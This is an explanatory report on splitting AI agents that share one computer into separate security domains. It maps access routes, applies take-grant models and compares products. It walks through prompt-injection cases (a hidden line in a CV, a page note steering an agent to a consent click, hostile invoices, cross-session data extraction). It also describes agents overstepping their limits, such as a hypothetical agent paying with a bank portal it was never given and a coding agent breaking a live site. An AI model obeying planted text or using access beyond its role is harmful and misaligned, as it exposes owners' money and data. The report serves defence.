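# Shared or separate security domains for AI agents that use the same files, sessions and credentials

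## What a security domain is and what agents on one computer share

An AI agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop until it reaches a goal. It can open files, click through websites, send mail and run commands. Many people now keep several agents on one computer and give each a different job. A security domain is a group of agents, data and accounts under one set of security rules, and the computer's owner has to decide whether the agents should form one domain or several. The decision matters most when one agent reads email from strangers and another can pay bills. If both can open the same files and the same signed-in bank page, anyone who can send an email may be able to reach the money.

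Suppose a small company runs four agents on one computer, under one login and with one browser.

| Agent | Job | Accounts the job needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Reads and answers the company's mail | A mailbox |
| Research | Looks up markets, suppliers and competitors | A search subscription |
| Books | Enters invoices and pays them | An accounting system and a bank portal |
| Release | Publishes the company's software and website | A code repository and a website host |

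When a supplier emails an invoice, Inbox saves it as a file, and Books opens the file and pays the invoice. Otherwise, no agent needs anything that belongs to another.

### Domains, boundaries and roles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary gives several definitions of *security domain*. The shortest is a "set of assets and resources subject to a common security policy". Others add that a single authority administers the domain, which doesn't help much here because one company owns all four agents, so they would always count as one domain. A policy can separate them. For example, "only Books may pay" puts Books in a different domain from Inbox, provided that something enforces it. Where nothing does, it is safer to assume that every agent can use everything, so this report uses a stricter definition than NIST's and treats agents as sharing a domain unless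 an enforced policy separates them.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a domain as the set of objects that a principal can access directly at a given moment. A principal is the entity to which a system grants permissions. If all four agents run under one user account, the operating system treats them as one principal.

A boundary is a technical limit that stops an agent in one domain from using what belongs to another, but it need not stop all traffic between them. Saltzer and Schroeder use "complete isolation" to mean that neither information nor control can flow between compartments, which would prevent Books from ever seeing an invoice. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a 2026 survey by Jing, Hu and colleagues, offers a more workable rule. Each interface between components has a contract that fixes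 how much trust, authority, capability and stored state may pass, and a violation occurs only when a transfer exceeds that contract. An invoice may therefore give Books an amount and a supplier's name, but it violates the contract if a sentence in it gets Books to change the supplier's bank details.

A role is the job given to an agent, with the access that the job needs. The standard rule for how much access to give is the principle of least privilege. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, quotes Saltzer and Schroeder's version for a university security course, which says that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder argued that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of privileged programs that can interact, which leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse.

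Agents on ordinary computers are far from this. *TClone* (2026) compared what a normal machine exposes with what people and agents used during tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. The machine exposed more than 400 system calls (requests a program can make to the operating system) and over 100,000 files. The tasks used roughly a quarter of the system calls and orders of magnitude fewer files. Benchmark tasks are short, so a role that runs for a year would presumably use more, and file counts treat a holiday photo and a bank token alike. But the gap is too wide for either limitation to explain.

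### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application. The applicant can influence the model without access to the recruiter's system.

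David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is hard to fix by comparing it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which specify in advance which part is the command, so the database never runs the rest. A language model has no equivalent way to separate commands from other text, because it predicts the next token, or piece of text, from all the text before it, whoever wrote it. Training and warning labels make an attack less likely to work, but he sees a good chance that prompt injection will never be solved the way SQL injection was.

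The text can also look harmless. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes an agent whose user wants a summary of a page about a billing export. Someone has added a note to the page that the export is waiting on an access review, with instructions to choose the default positive option on that screen and then write the summary. The link leads to another service's consent page, where a click grants access that the user never mentioned. Because the note reads like a colleague's handover, a filter that looks for "ignore previous instructions" would pass it.

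What an attacker gains by misleading an agent depends on what that agent can do. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this with a slightly altered story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users ran a compiler, a program that translates code, and could name a file for its debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues also let the compiler write files in its own directory so it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the file for the debugging output. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

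A confused deputy is a program that someone else misleads into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy's compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the company, and had no way to indicate which one it was using. Hardy also observed that the compiler's code for writing output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody added the permission. Similarly, if someone gives a mail agent access to a bank account, the way it reads email can go from harmless to dangerous even though its instructions haven't changed.

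Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would write statistics with the company's token and debugging output with the user's, so it could not mix them up. This helps less when the deputy is a language model, because the model that picks the token has also read the attacker's text. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do. He also cites a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent reading a stranger's email should have no access to the company's bank account, because the stranger has none.

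The rule suits Inbox well. Taken literally, though, it would stop Books from doing its job, because Books has to read invoices written by strangers and pay some of them. Books needs a check between reading a stranger's text and making a payment, and separating its account from Inbox's doesn't provide one.

### Harm with and without an attacker

Much of the discussion of agent security assumes an attacker. In January 2026, NIST asked for public comment on a wider set of risks. Its request (Federal Register, 2026) covers attacks during a model's training and use, as well as models that harm security when no adversary is involved.

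Part of the risk is plain mistakes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described one in its response to NIST. A user who wants to delete one person's emails from the last month asks an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The agent deletes every email from the last month and every email from that person. Nobody has attacked the agent, and it stays within its permissions.

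The other part is an agent that exceeds its instructions. CADE's *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems* summarizes the NIST request and lists specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of a goal in a way that its author didn't want, and actions that conflict with human intent. Suppose the company tells Release to have the website running by noon. The host is out of capacity, so Release uses the bank portal it finds open in the browser to pay for a larger plan. Release understood the task but used access that nobody had meant it to have.

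Each cause has its own remedies inside the model. A filter for injected text doesn't prevent a misread request, and clearer instructions won't deter an attacker. A boundary works against all three causes because it doesn't depend on why an agent tries to open the bank portal. It protects one role's accounts from the other roles, but it doesn't stop Books from using its own access to pay the wrong supplier.

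### Four routes between agents

Access spreads from one agent to another on the same computer by files, browser sessions, credentials, and messages together with conversation histories.

Files are the simplest route between agents. An agent that can read a folder can leak its contents, and an agent that can write to it can plant text for the next reader. The agents don't need to be in contact. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) sets its attacks among personal assistants that have no channel to each other and no shared memory. Alice's assistant summarises a report and later drafts a handover document from it, and the two assistants are linked when Bob's reads that document. Invoices get from Inbox to Books in the same way.

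A browser session is the signed-in state, usually held in cookies, that lets a browser act as a user without a new login. The website identifies the user by the cookie, so if Books has signed in to the bank portal and Inbox opens it in the same browser, the portal treats Inbox as the signed-in customer. The browser's same-origin policy stops a script on one site from reading another site's pages, but it doesn't stop an agent from reading a note on one site, following the link and clicking a button on the next, as the agent with the billing export did. Short timeouts and second logins limit this kind of access on some sites, and a bank is more likely than most to have them.

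Credentials are passwords, keys and tokens. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), an audit of three agent programs, found them in configuration files and in environment variables, the settings that a program passes to every program it starts. It reports that each tool and sub-agent inherits these credentials, and that any process under the same user ID can read them. Inbox can then read Release's key to the code repository, though nobody gave it to Inbox.

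Connectors, the links through which an agent uses outside services such as mail or a calendar, also belong to this route. A well-built connector keeps its token off the computer, so the agent can't copy it. But the agent can still use the service, and so can every other agent on the account if the connector serves them all. Restricting the use of a credential is a separate task from hiding it, and is easy to overlook.

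Messages let one agent ask another for information or work. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes agents that request more context than they need and agents that gain privileges by delegating tasks to more privileged agents. Inbox doesn't need the bank portal if it can write "please pay this today" to Books. Agents' conversation histories, which store messages and tool results, can also expose old information. A password that appeared once in an error message can stay in the history for months, and the survey warns that later plans may replay it. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested four agent programs, including OpenClaw. In all four, a person who could only message the agent was able to extract data from another user's session within three attempts. They tested two people sharing an agent rather than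 two agents sharing a computer, but the stored sessions are the same kind of record.

The routes also connect, and no single agent can notice when data passes along several of them. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes an accounting agent that reads payroll data, a finance agent that writes a report from it, and a sales agent that emails the report to a customer. Each step looks ordinary to the agent that takes it, and the sales agent has no record of where the figures came from.

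### Why names, prompts and screens leave the routes open

On each route, some component decides whether to allow a request, and two agents are separate there only if that component can tell them apart. The operating system checks the user ID and the bank checks the cookie, and both are the same for Inbox and Books. The four agents have different names, instructions and windows, but neither check uses these.

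Instructions fail for another reason. "Never open the bank portal" in Inbox's prompt reaches the language model, which chooses what to do, but the model also reads the stranger's email. Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model applies this kind of security guidance, so later text can override it. An operating system enforces its limits from beneath the program, where the program can't override them. In many agent programs of the type the researchers studied, the model, its tools, its memory and its file access are all in one trust domain, with nothing beneath to enforce the rule. Although a prompt isn't a boundary, it is still worth writing because it probably prevents some accidental mistakes.

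Separate screens keep agents from getting in each other's way, so Books can fill in a form while Research scrolls through a report, but the agents still share a disk and cookies. xAI's *Use the computer and apps*, the documentation for its Grok Bot agents, says that each agent gets its own screen on a shared computer and that the screens are "not separate security boundaries". The four agents in the example likewise form one security domain, in which strangers can write to Inbox and the bank portal is already signed in.

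## Working out what each agent can reach

Before splitting the company's four agents into separate domains, the owner should map what each agent can use and work out how much access each possible split would remove. An agent's direct reach is everything it can read or use itself, whether or not its role requires that access. Its indirect reach is what it can bring about by influencing another agent that has more access. An owner who counts only direct reach will overestimate how well the agents are separated.

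### Drawing the map

The work goes in this order:

1. List the agents, accounts, folders, browser sessions and stored credentials, and the paths by which messages travel. Add the outsiders who can put text in front of an agent. For Inbox, that means anyone who has the company's email address.
2. Mark which of these things each role needs.
3. Mark which of them each agent can use.
4. Mark which other agents each agent can influence.
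5. Pick an agent. Add everything it can use and every agent it can influence, then everything those agents can use and influence, and repeat until nothing new appears.

An agent's needs are hard to mark. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set that a user's request requires, and notes that this set is often unknown in advance. A role's needs are easier to determine than a single request's, because the owner can review a month of Books's work and see which accounts it opened. The review will miss rare jobs such as the annual tax return, but this does little harm, since Books will fail at the tax return and the owner will find out why. Access that no role needs causes no failure, so nobody looks for it.

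To work out what each agent can use, the owner should identify which user ID, cookie or key opens each account, and then which agents have it.

Agent A can influence agent B whenever B reads something that A can write. Ji and colleagues list five ways for an attack to enter a system of agents: a user's request, a tool result, a document from a database that the agent searches, a message from another agent, and an untrustworthy agent from a third party. Files in a shared folder count as tool results because agents open them with a tool, so owners who look only for chat messages between agents will miss the influence that passes through the folder.

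The same researchers assume that agents exceed their privileges only when hostile input prompts them to. The map doesn't depend on that assumption, because an agent can directly reach the same things with or without an attacker.

The last step can be written as a formula. Let D(a) be the set of accounts that agent a can use directly. Let I(a) be the set containing a itself, the agents it can influence, the agents that those can influence, and so on. The total reach of a is

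T(a) = the union of D(b) over every agent b in I(a).

The search always ends, because a computer has a finite number of agents and accounts.

### Counting reach for the four agents

Four agents and six accounts make 24 possible agent-account pairs. Inbox and Research each need one account, and Books and Release each need two, so they need six pairs in total. If the agents share one login and one browser, each can reach all six accounts, so 18 of the 24 pairs are unnecessary.

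If the owner puts Inbox and Research in one domain and Books and Release in another, Inbox and Research can each use two accounts, and Books and Release can each use four. That makes 12 agent-account pairs. With four domains, one per agent, only the six necessary pairs remain.

Suppose a stranger sends an email that gives them control of Inbox. The only planned link between roles is the invoice that Inbox saves and Books opens. The table shows how many accounts the stranger can reach through Inbox alone, and how many if Books also obeys instructions hidden in an invoice.

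| Design | Pairs allowed | Inbox's direct reach | Inbox's total reach if Books obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| One domain | 4 × 6 = 24 | 6 | 6 |
| Two domains | (2 × 2) + (2 × 4) = 12 | 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Four domains | 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The benefit of two domains disappears if Books follows instructions in an invoice. The total returns to six because Books can also use Release's accounts. Four domains keep the total at three: the mailbox, the accounting system and the bank portal.

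The bank portal is still on that list, though. Four domains protect the code, the website and the search subscription, but the company's money remains exposed if Books trusts whatever an invoice contains. Checking the invoices without separating the agents doesn't work either, because in a single domain Inbox can open the bank portal itself. The company needs both the four domains and a file review that stops the hidden instructions, so that the stranger gets only the mailbox.

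The owner should repeat the count for every agent that reads outsiders' text. Research reads web pages that anyone can write. In the two-domain design, it can also write to the folder where Inbox saves invoices, so a hijacked Research can reach six accounts in total. In the four-domain design, it can reach only the search subscription, because no other agent reads its work.

These counts give a search subscription the same weight as a bank account. They are good for comparing designs, but the owner should also follow the links backwards from the one or two accounts whose misuse could do the most damage, to see which agents can reach them.

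### Rights that spread from one agent to another

The map so far treats each agent's direct reach as fixed, but agents can pass access to each other, for example by saving a key in a shared folder. The take-grant model, which Lipton and Snyder (1977) set out in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, describes how far rights can spread this way.

The model represents a computer system as a graph. Each point is either a subject, which can act, or an object, which can't. An agent is a subject and a file is usually an object. An arrow from x to z is labelled with the set of rights that x holds over z, such as r for read and w for write. The notation rights(x, z) means this set.

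Two rights affect the others. Take, or t, lets its holder copy rights from another point. Grant, or g, lets its holder give rights to another point. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, states the rules for three different points x, y and z, where x is a subject and α is any set of rights:

| Rule | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Take | t ∈ rights(x, y) and α ⊆ rights(y, z) | x adds α to rights(x, z) |
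| Grant | g ∈ rights(x, y) and α ⊆ rights(x, z) | x adds α to rights(y, z) |

A subject can also create a new point, with any rights over it, and can remove its own rights over something.

Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* explains the take rule with office keys. Alice may read secret documents and has a key to the vault that holds them. When she leaves the office, she locks the vault key in her desk. Bobby, the head of building security, isn't cleared to read the documents, but he has a master key to the desks, so he can copy Alice's vault key. The vault key stands for the read right and the desk key for the take right. On the company's computer, any program that can read Release's environment variables is in Bobby's position.

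Grant is no safer than take, even though it only lets an agent give rights away. Snyder's report includes a four-step derivation that shows why. Suppose Inbox can grant rights to Books but has no take right over it, and Books has the right u to use the bank portal. In symbols, g ∈ rights(Inbox, Books) and u ∈ rights(Books, bank).

1. Inbox creates a folder and gives itself t and g over it.
2. Inbox grants Books the right g over the folder.
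3. Books grants the folder the right u over the bank portal. In practice, it saves a working session cookie there.
4. Inbox takes u over the bank portal from the folder.

At the end, u ∈ rights(Inbox, bank). Inbox could at first only give rights to Books, but it finished with Books's access to the bank. Step 3 needed Books to act, but Books didn't have to understand what it was doing. Telling Books to save its session files in the shared folder as a backup might be enough.

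In general, if two subjects joined by a take or grant arrow cooperate, rights can pass either way between them, whichever way the arrow points. Bishop calls a largest possible group of subjects joined directly by such arrows an *island*. Any member of an island can obtain any right that another member has. An island is very close to a security domain, so the owner can use islands to check the planned domains. If two agents can pass credentials to each other, they belong in the same domain on the map, even if the plan separates them.

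Snyder contrasts the take-grant model with a more general one, for which Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a right will ever spread to a given place. Take-grant has a fixed set of rules, and an algorithm can answer the question in time proportional to the size of the graph. The owner can therefore get a definite answer without having to imagine every sequence of steps, which matters more than speed when there are only four agents.

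### Information that moves without any right to it

An agent can learn what a file contains without ever getting permission to open it. In *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, Bishop and Snyder (1979) give an example with two users, Baker and Charlie, who each have a private file and share a mailbox. Charlie copies his file into the mailbox at Baker's request, and Baker reads the copy. Baker still has no right to read the original. The copy may be incomplete, and it won't change when Charlie updates the file.

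They then add Abel, who has a take right over Baker and uses it to get the right to read the mailbox. Charlie may believe he is sharing the file only with Baker, but Abel can read it too.

Bishop and Snyder added four rules to the model to trace such movements. Under each rule, x becomes able to learn something from z, and only subjects can do the reading or writing.

| Rule | Condition | Example |
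|---|---|---|
| Post | r ∈ rights(x, y) and w ∈ rights(z, y) | Release writes a log to a shared folder, and Research reads it |
| Pass | w ∈ rights(y, x) and r ∈ rights(y, z) | Books reads the bank balance and copies it into a report |
| Spy | r ∈ rights(x, y) and r ∈ rights(y, z) | Research reads Books's conversation history, and Books reads the bank balance |
| Find | w ∈ rights(y, x) and w ∈ rights(z, y) | Inbox sends Books a message, and Books copies it into a report |

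In the pass and find examples, x is the report, and "learns" means only that the report now contains the information. The rules can be chained, so Research can learn the bank balance if it reads a report that Books wrote. Bishop and Snyder proved that two objects in a row always block a chain, because information doesn't get from one file to another unless something active reads or writes it. An owner who wants to cut a path would therefore look for an agent that can read on one side and write on the other.

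The textbook *Access Control Systems* describes information flow in the take-grant model as a generalization of transitive closure, which is found by following links until nothing new appears. The mapping procedure follows links in the same way, but by hand.

These flows are more dangerous with AI agents than the 1979 rules suggest. Bishop and Snyder separate information from authority, so reading a copy of a file gives Baker no new rights. But session cookies and many access keys work for whoever holds a copy. If Books pastes a key into a report that Research can read, Research gains authority as well as information. On the map, the right to read a file that contains a working key should therefore count as a take right.

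The other feature is prompt injection. Any text that passes from Inbox to Books could let Inbox use Books's authority, whereas in the 1979 model Inbox gains nothing when Books reads its message. The mapping procedure therefore marks influence separately.

In *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop shows that complete isolation requires a graph with no path for rights or information between any two subjects. The company isolates its four domains less strictly, leaving the invoice folder open on purpose.

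### A possible path may be an unlikely one

All of these rules describe what could happen if everyone cooperated. Bishop and Snyder call full cooperation a prudent assumption but doubt that it is realistic. Bishop goes further and treats any possible transfer of information as if it had already occurred. That is reasonable when deciding where to put a boundary, since nobody knows in advance which email will fool an agent. But it helps less with choosing which problem to fix first, because the map doesn't distinguish an unlikely path from one that works every time.

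Transfers of rights can be roughly ranked by how many parties must cooperate. Snyder worked out how to find the smallest number needed for any transfer, and Bishop and Snyder suggest using it to judge how likely the transfer is, because a large group is harder to enlist than a small one. In the single domain, a hijacked Inbox can use the bank portal without help from any other agent. With two or four domains, it needs Books to carry out its instructions. Separation therefore makes the attack harder, even though the bank is within total reach under all three designs.

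Bishop's office example illustrates both direct and indirect reach. Bobby has direct reach because he can copy the vault key whatever Alice does. Cathy, who sits behind Alice, has indirect reach because she can see the documents only if Alice reads them at her desk while the partition between the two is down for repairs. An owner with little time should remove cases of direct reach first.

The number of agents that must cooperate is less informative for AI agents than for people. Persuading two clerks to break a rule is usually harder than persuading one. But if Books and Release run on the same language model, an instruction that fools one will probably fool the other, so a path that needs both may be almost as likely as a path that needs one. An agent can also cooperate without bad intent. Snyder's definition of theft forbids the owner of a right from granting it to anyone, but allows the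 owner to help in other ways, because someone could trick the owner into helping.

A map can also make a system look safer than it is. Bishop distinguishes a safe model, in which no sequence of rules leads to the unwanted transfer, from a secure system, which must also implement the model correctly. Even if the map shows no path from Research to the bank portal, Research may still be able to reach it if the map is incomplete or if the operating system or browser fails to enforce a boundary. The method can still help with real systems. The Purdue doctoral thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* concludes that an extended version of the take-grant model can find security flaws in existing systems.

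### Data isolation as a check on each transfer

The map helps an owner decide what to allow before the agents start work. Another approach is to check each transfer while they are working. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a formal definition of *data isolation* for this purpose. They use *source* for anything that produces information, including users, files, tools, websites and the agent itself. A graph G = (S, R) contains the set of sources S and a set R of permitted pairs. When an agent sends some information x in a tool call, L(x) is the set of sources that x came from. If S′ is the set of destinations, data isolation requires

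(s, s′) ∈ R for every s ∈ L(x) and every s′ ∈ S′.

In an example from Siu and colleagues, a cooking assistant learns a grocery budget from one user and mentions it to another in a later session. R contains no permission for the budget to go from the first user to the second, so the assistant has violated data isolation. Siu and colleagues point out that current benchmarks usually clear an agent's context between tasks, so they can't detect such leaks.

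The formula works only if L gives the data's original source. For example, a finance agent might put payroll data in a report, and a sales agent might then include that data in an email. The check blocks the email if L traces the figures back to the payroll system, but allows it if L records only that the sales agent read a report. Siu and colleagues describe L as an ideal that real systems can only approximate. The take-grant rules don't need this record because they follow every permitted path in advance, but for the same reason they can't show whether a particular report contains payroll data.

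Data isolation would also miss the attack on Books. Inbox may send invoices to Books, and Books may send payment details to the bank. If an invoice contains a criminal's account number, every data transfer is between a permitted pair, but the money still goes to the wrong place. Siu and colleagues address this with separate conditions requiring that an instruction come from an authorized source and that the action serve the user's task.

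Their graph also has only one kind of arrow, for permission "to access or influence". An owner who uses it should label each arrow with the permission it represents, as the take-grant model does. Otherwise, a permission for Books to read Inbox's files is easy to confuse with a permission for Inbox to tell Books what to do.

### What maps often miss

The most common omissions are things that look minor but lead to something larger. They act like the key to Alice's desk.

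Password-reset mail is the most serious path for this company. Many services let anyone who can read the account holder's email set a new password. Suppose the search subscription, accounting system, code repository and website host all send reset links to the company mailbox, and the bank requires a second form of identification. Inbox then has a direct reach of five accounts in the four-domain design, instead of the one shown in the table. If Books also obeys a hidden instruction, the total is six, the same as with no separation. Unlike the take rule, a reset replaces the old password and may lock out the agent that was using it, so somebody will probably notice, though perhaps only after the damage is done. Sending reset links to an address that no agent can read closes this path.

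Refresh tokens are easy to overlook because they do nothing visible. Many services give a program an access token that expires quickly, often within an hour, and a refresh token that the program can exchange for new access tokens over a much longer period. An owner who finds only the access token will record that the agent's access ends the same day. But an agent that copies the refresh token may keep its access for months, and changing the account's password doesn't always revoke the token.

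Startup scripts are files that a computer runs when someone logs in or a program starts. Bishop notes that the same piece of memory can be an object while it is idle and a subject while the computer executes it, and the same is true of a script. If Inbox can edit a script that runs under Books's account, the commands it adds run with Books's access, and nobody has to fool a language model. If all four accounts run the same script and Inbox can edit it, Inbox can reach all six accounts, however carefully the owner has separated them. The same risk applies to scheduled jobs, browser extensions and plug-ins. Many agents also load instruction files at the start of a session, and editing those can influence the agent, although the files don't run commands themselves.

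Backups and synchronized folders can also undo a separation by putting a readable copy of one agent's files where another agent can open it. A link between two services can undo a separation too. For example, if the website host publishes whatever appears in the code repository, anyone who can write to the repository can change the website without an account at the host. For each item on the list, the owner should therefore ask what else it gives access to, and add the answer to the map before following the links again.

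## Choosing between one domain and several

Once the map is finished, the owner can decide how many domains the agents need. Two agent products, Grok Bot and OpenClaw, put all of one user's agents in a single domain by design. On Windows, Microsoft instead gives each agent its own account.

### The case for one shared computer

In Grok Bot, a user's agents, which xAI calls Bots, share a computer in the cloud. According to xAI's *Frequently asked questions*, they share its files, browser sessions and logins "so they can hand work off". One Bot can download a spreadsheet and another can open it, without anyone copying the file or signing in again.

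xAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* describes a separate virtual machine for each user. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own memory, devices and kernel, the core of an operating system. One user's Bots can't reach another user's machine. Bots belonging to the same user keep separate conversations and learned roles, but xAI advises treating any file or login on the computer as available to all of them and not relying on separate Bots as a security boundary. Work that needs its own computer and credentials should get its own user account.

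xAI tries to limit what Bots do inside the shared computer. A second model reviews sensitive actions and can hold one until the user approves it. Email from a scheduled routine stays a draft until the user presses Send. These checks are a serious alternative to separation because they can stop a bad payment whichever Bot attempts it. But they do little to stop a hijacked Bot from reading files that another Bot saved. Users can also turn the review off unless an administrator on the Enterprise plan prevents it. Pirch and colleagues warn that people get tired of approval requests and grant too much.

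OpenClaw is an open-source program that people run on their own machines, with a gateway that passes incoming messages to agents. According to its *Security trust model*, OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per gateway, for a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. People who don't trust each other need separate gateways, preferably under separate operating-system users or on separate hosts. By default, agents on the same gateway can read and message each other's sessions, and a single operator's agents can run commands on the host without asking. The maintainers say they chose the second default intentionally, for user experience. The reasoning seems to be that someone who owns all the agents could open all the files anyway, so separating the agents would mostly inconvenience the owner.

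The makers' bug policies show which separations they commit to maintaining. OpenClaw's maintainers take no action on a report of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. They don't count the default access between agents' sessions as a vulnerability either. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) commits Microsoft to defending the boundaries around its agents under its usual criteria for security fixes. So if Inbox reads Books's history inside one OpenClaw gateway, the owner has to change a setting to prevent it. If an agent broke out of its space on Windows, Microsoft's policy suggests that the company would have to fix the flaw.

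### Why one owner can still need several domains

xAI and OpenClaw's maintainers separate people who might harm each other. The company in the example has only one owner, but its agents read text from many strangers.

Under one of OpenClaw's rules, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority to use them. The maintainers give this as the reason users who distrust each other can't share an agent. An email to Inbox is also such a message, so every stranger who has the company's address shares Inbox's authority. In a single domain, that authority extends to the bank portal. The owner trusts all four agents, but the people who write to them may still be untrustworthy.

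In a survey of existing research, Jing and colleagues trace how such an attack spreads. They divide an agent system into five interfaces, where an agent meets its user, its tools, the actions it carries out, other agents and the outside environment. They classify a failure by the first interface where isolation breaks. An instruction hidden on a web page breaks isolation at the environment and may then spread into tool calls, messages to other agents and stored memory, so a defence at one interface doesn't make the whole system safe. They suggest that dividing up memory and privileges may be a more durable defence than filtering prompts. However, they find the research on isolation between agents less systematic than the research on injected text. The survey supports separation by explaining how failures spread, but it doesn't measure how much separation helps.

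Pirch and colleagues tested sixteen attacks on four agent programs, including extracting data from another user's session. Five of the attacks targeted the program and its host, for example by changing the agent's code or collecting stored credentials. All five worked on OpenClaw, which by default doesn't use a sandbox (a restricted space that exposes only chosen files and connections to the program inside). On the three programs with sandboxes, the same five attacks succeeded in only two of fifteen attempts.

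Another five attacks targeted the separation between users, between add-on skills, and between a skill and the agent's memory. All five worked on NemoClaw, even though it runs the whole agent inside a container. The container protected much of the host, but everything inside it still shared one domain. If the owner put all four of the company's agents in one container, Inbox could still use the bank portal.

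*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform with much smaller security domains. Each user and task gets its own running copy of an agent. The agent and its tool servers run in separate containers, so a hijacked tool server can't see the agent's files or processes. The containers share only a local network connection. Benkovich and Valkov work for the company that makes Agyn, and the paper reports no attack tests, so it is stronger evidence that the design can be built than that it resists attack.

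Microsoft's version for ordinary computers is called agent workspace. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains that each agent gets its own Windows account and works in a separate session with its own desktop. Permission for one agent doesn't automatically extend to another. However, an agent can ask for access to the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders, and a single setting for each agent covers all six. Agents can also open any folder that every signed-in user can open, and use any app installed for all users. If the Inbox and Books agents both have access to the six folders, they can read each other's files there.

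When Microsoft last updated that page in December 2025, agent workspace was still a preview, off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) introduced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which lets developers list the files and network addresses an agent may use, which Windows then enforces. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes a range that begins with isolated processes and sessions, with small virtual machines and Linux containers planned. Microsoft announced MXC's general release in October, in *Microsoft Execution Containers*.

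The October announcement also gives an example that involves no attacker, like the one in which Release pays for a larger hosting plan. A coding agent updating a website might change the production server's configuration because that seems the fastest way to finish, and break the live site. Microsoft concludes that an agent "cannot be its own security authority".

### If the attack can travel in a handover

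An owner might object that keeping Inbox out of the bank portal doesn't help, because Inbox has to pass invoices to Books anyway, and a hostile invoice could still get Books to pay a criminal.

Under Jing and colleagues' definition, the invoice is allowed and only the hidden instruction is a violation. That doesn't tell the owner how often such an instruction will succeed, but a little arithmetic helps. Let q be the chance that Books obeys one hostile invoice, and let n be the number of hostile invoices that reach it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

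1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose q, the chance that one hostile invoice succeeds, is 1%. Ten invoices then have about a 10% chance of success, and a hundred have about a 63% chance. In a single domain, an attacker who controls Inbox doesn't need Books. With separation, the attacker has to keep trying, and the failed invoices pile up in a folder where somebody may notice them. If a file review cuts q to 0.1% and a message limit keeps n to ten, the chance of success falls to about 1%.

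These figures are invented, and real attempts aren't independent. An attacker may improve the wording after each failure, or the same text may fail every time. But the formula shows when the objection is right. If two agents exchange free text all day and each does what the other asks, q is high and n is practically unlimited, so a boundary between them would do little against an attacker, though it could still stop accidents.

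Separate domains also protect information that the agents don't pass to each other. Inbox sends invoices to Books, and Books doesn't have to send anything back. If the two shared a domain, a hijacked Inbox could read the company's accounts. With separate domains, it can still send Books a false invoice, but it can't read the accounts unless Books puts them somewhere Inbox can open.

### The means of separation, from weakest to strongest

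The owner has six main ways to keep agents apart.

| Means | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Some accidental misuse | Everything the agent can open, once other text overrides the prompt |
| Folder permissions in the agent program | Use of the program's file tool on the wrong folder | Shell commands, the browser and other programs under the same user |
| Operating-system users | Access to other users' private files, processes and browser profiles | Folders and apps open to everyone, local network services, flaws in the kernel |
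| Containers | Access to host files and connections that the owner hasn't allowed | Folders shared with the container, flaws in the kernel, anything else inside the same container |
| Virtual machines | Attacks through a shared kernel | Shared folders, online accounts signed in on both machines, flaws in the software that runs the virtual machines |
| Separate product accounts or hosts | Access to whatever a product shares within one account | Services that accept either account, password resets, handovers |

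How well prompts work depends on the model, and better models help. Pirch and colleagues first ran their attacks with Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, and all sixteen worked on OpenClaw. Only five worked with GPT-5.5, but the researchers had a limited budget and didn't tailor the OpenClaw attacks to the new model, as a determined attacker would. Changing the model made little difference on IronClaw, a program designed for security, where seven attacks worked with Qwen3.5 and six with GPT-5.5. In the case that changed, GPT-5.5 looked up another user's secret as asked, then redacted it in its reply.

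When all the agents run under one user account, folder permissions are weaker than they sound because the agent program has to enforce them itself. Limiting its file tool to one folder doesn't restrict shell commands, which can read any file that the user account can.

Separate operating-system users are the first of these methods that doesn't rely on the agent program. They work only if the agents don't have administrator rights and each has its own browser and home folder. xAI applies the same logic to a Grok Bot feature that lets teams on the Enterprise plan supply secret values to the scripts that set up their members' computers. If a computer takes its setup from two teams, it gets neither team's secrets, because both sets of scripts run as the same operating-system user.

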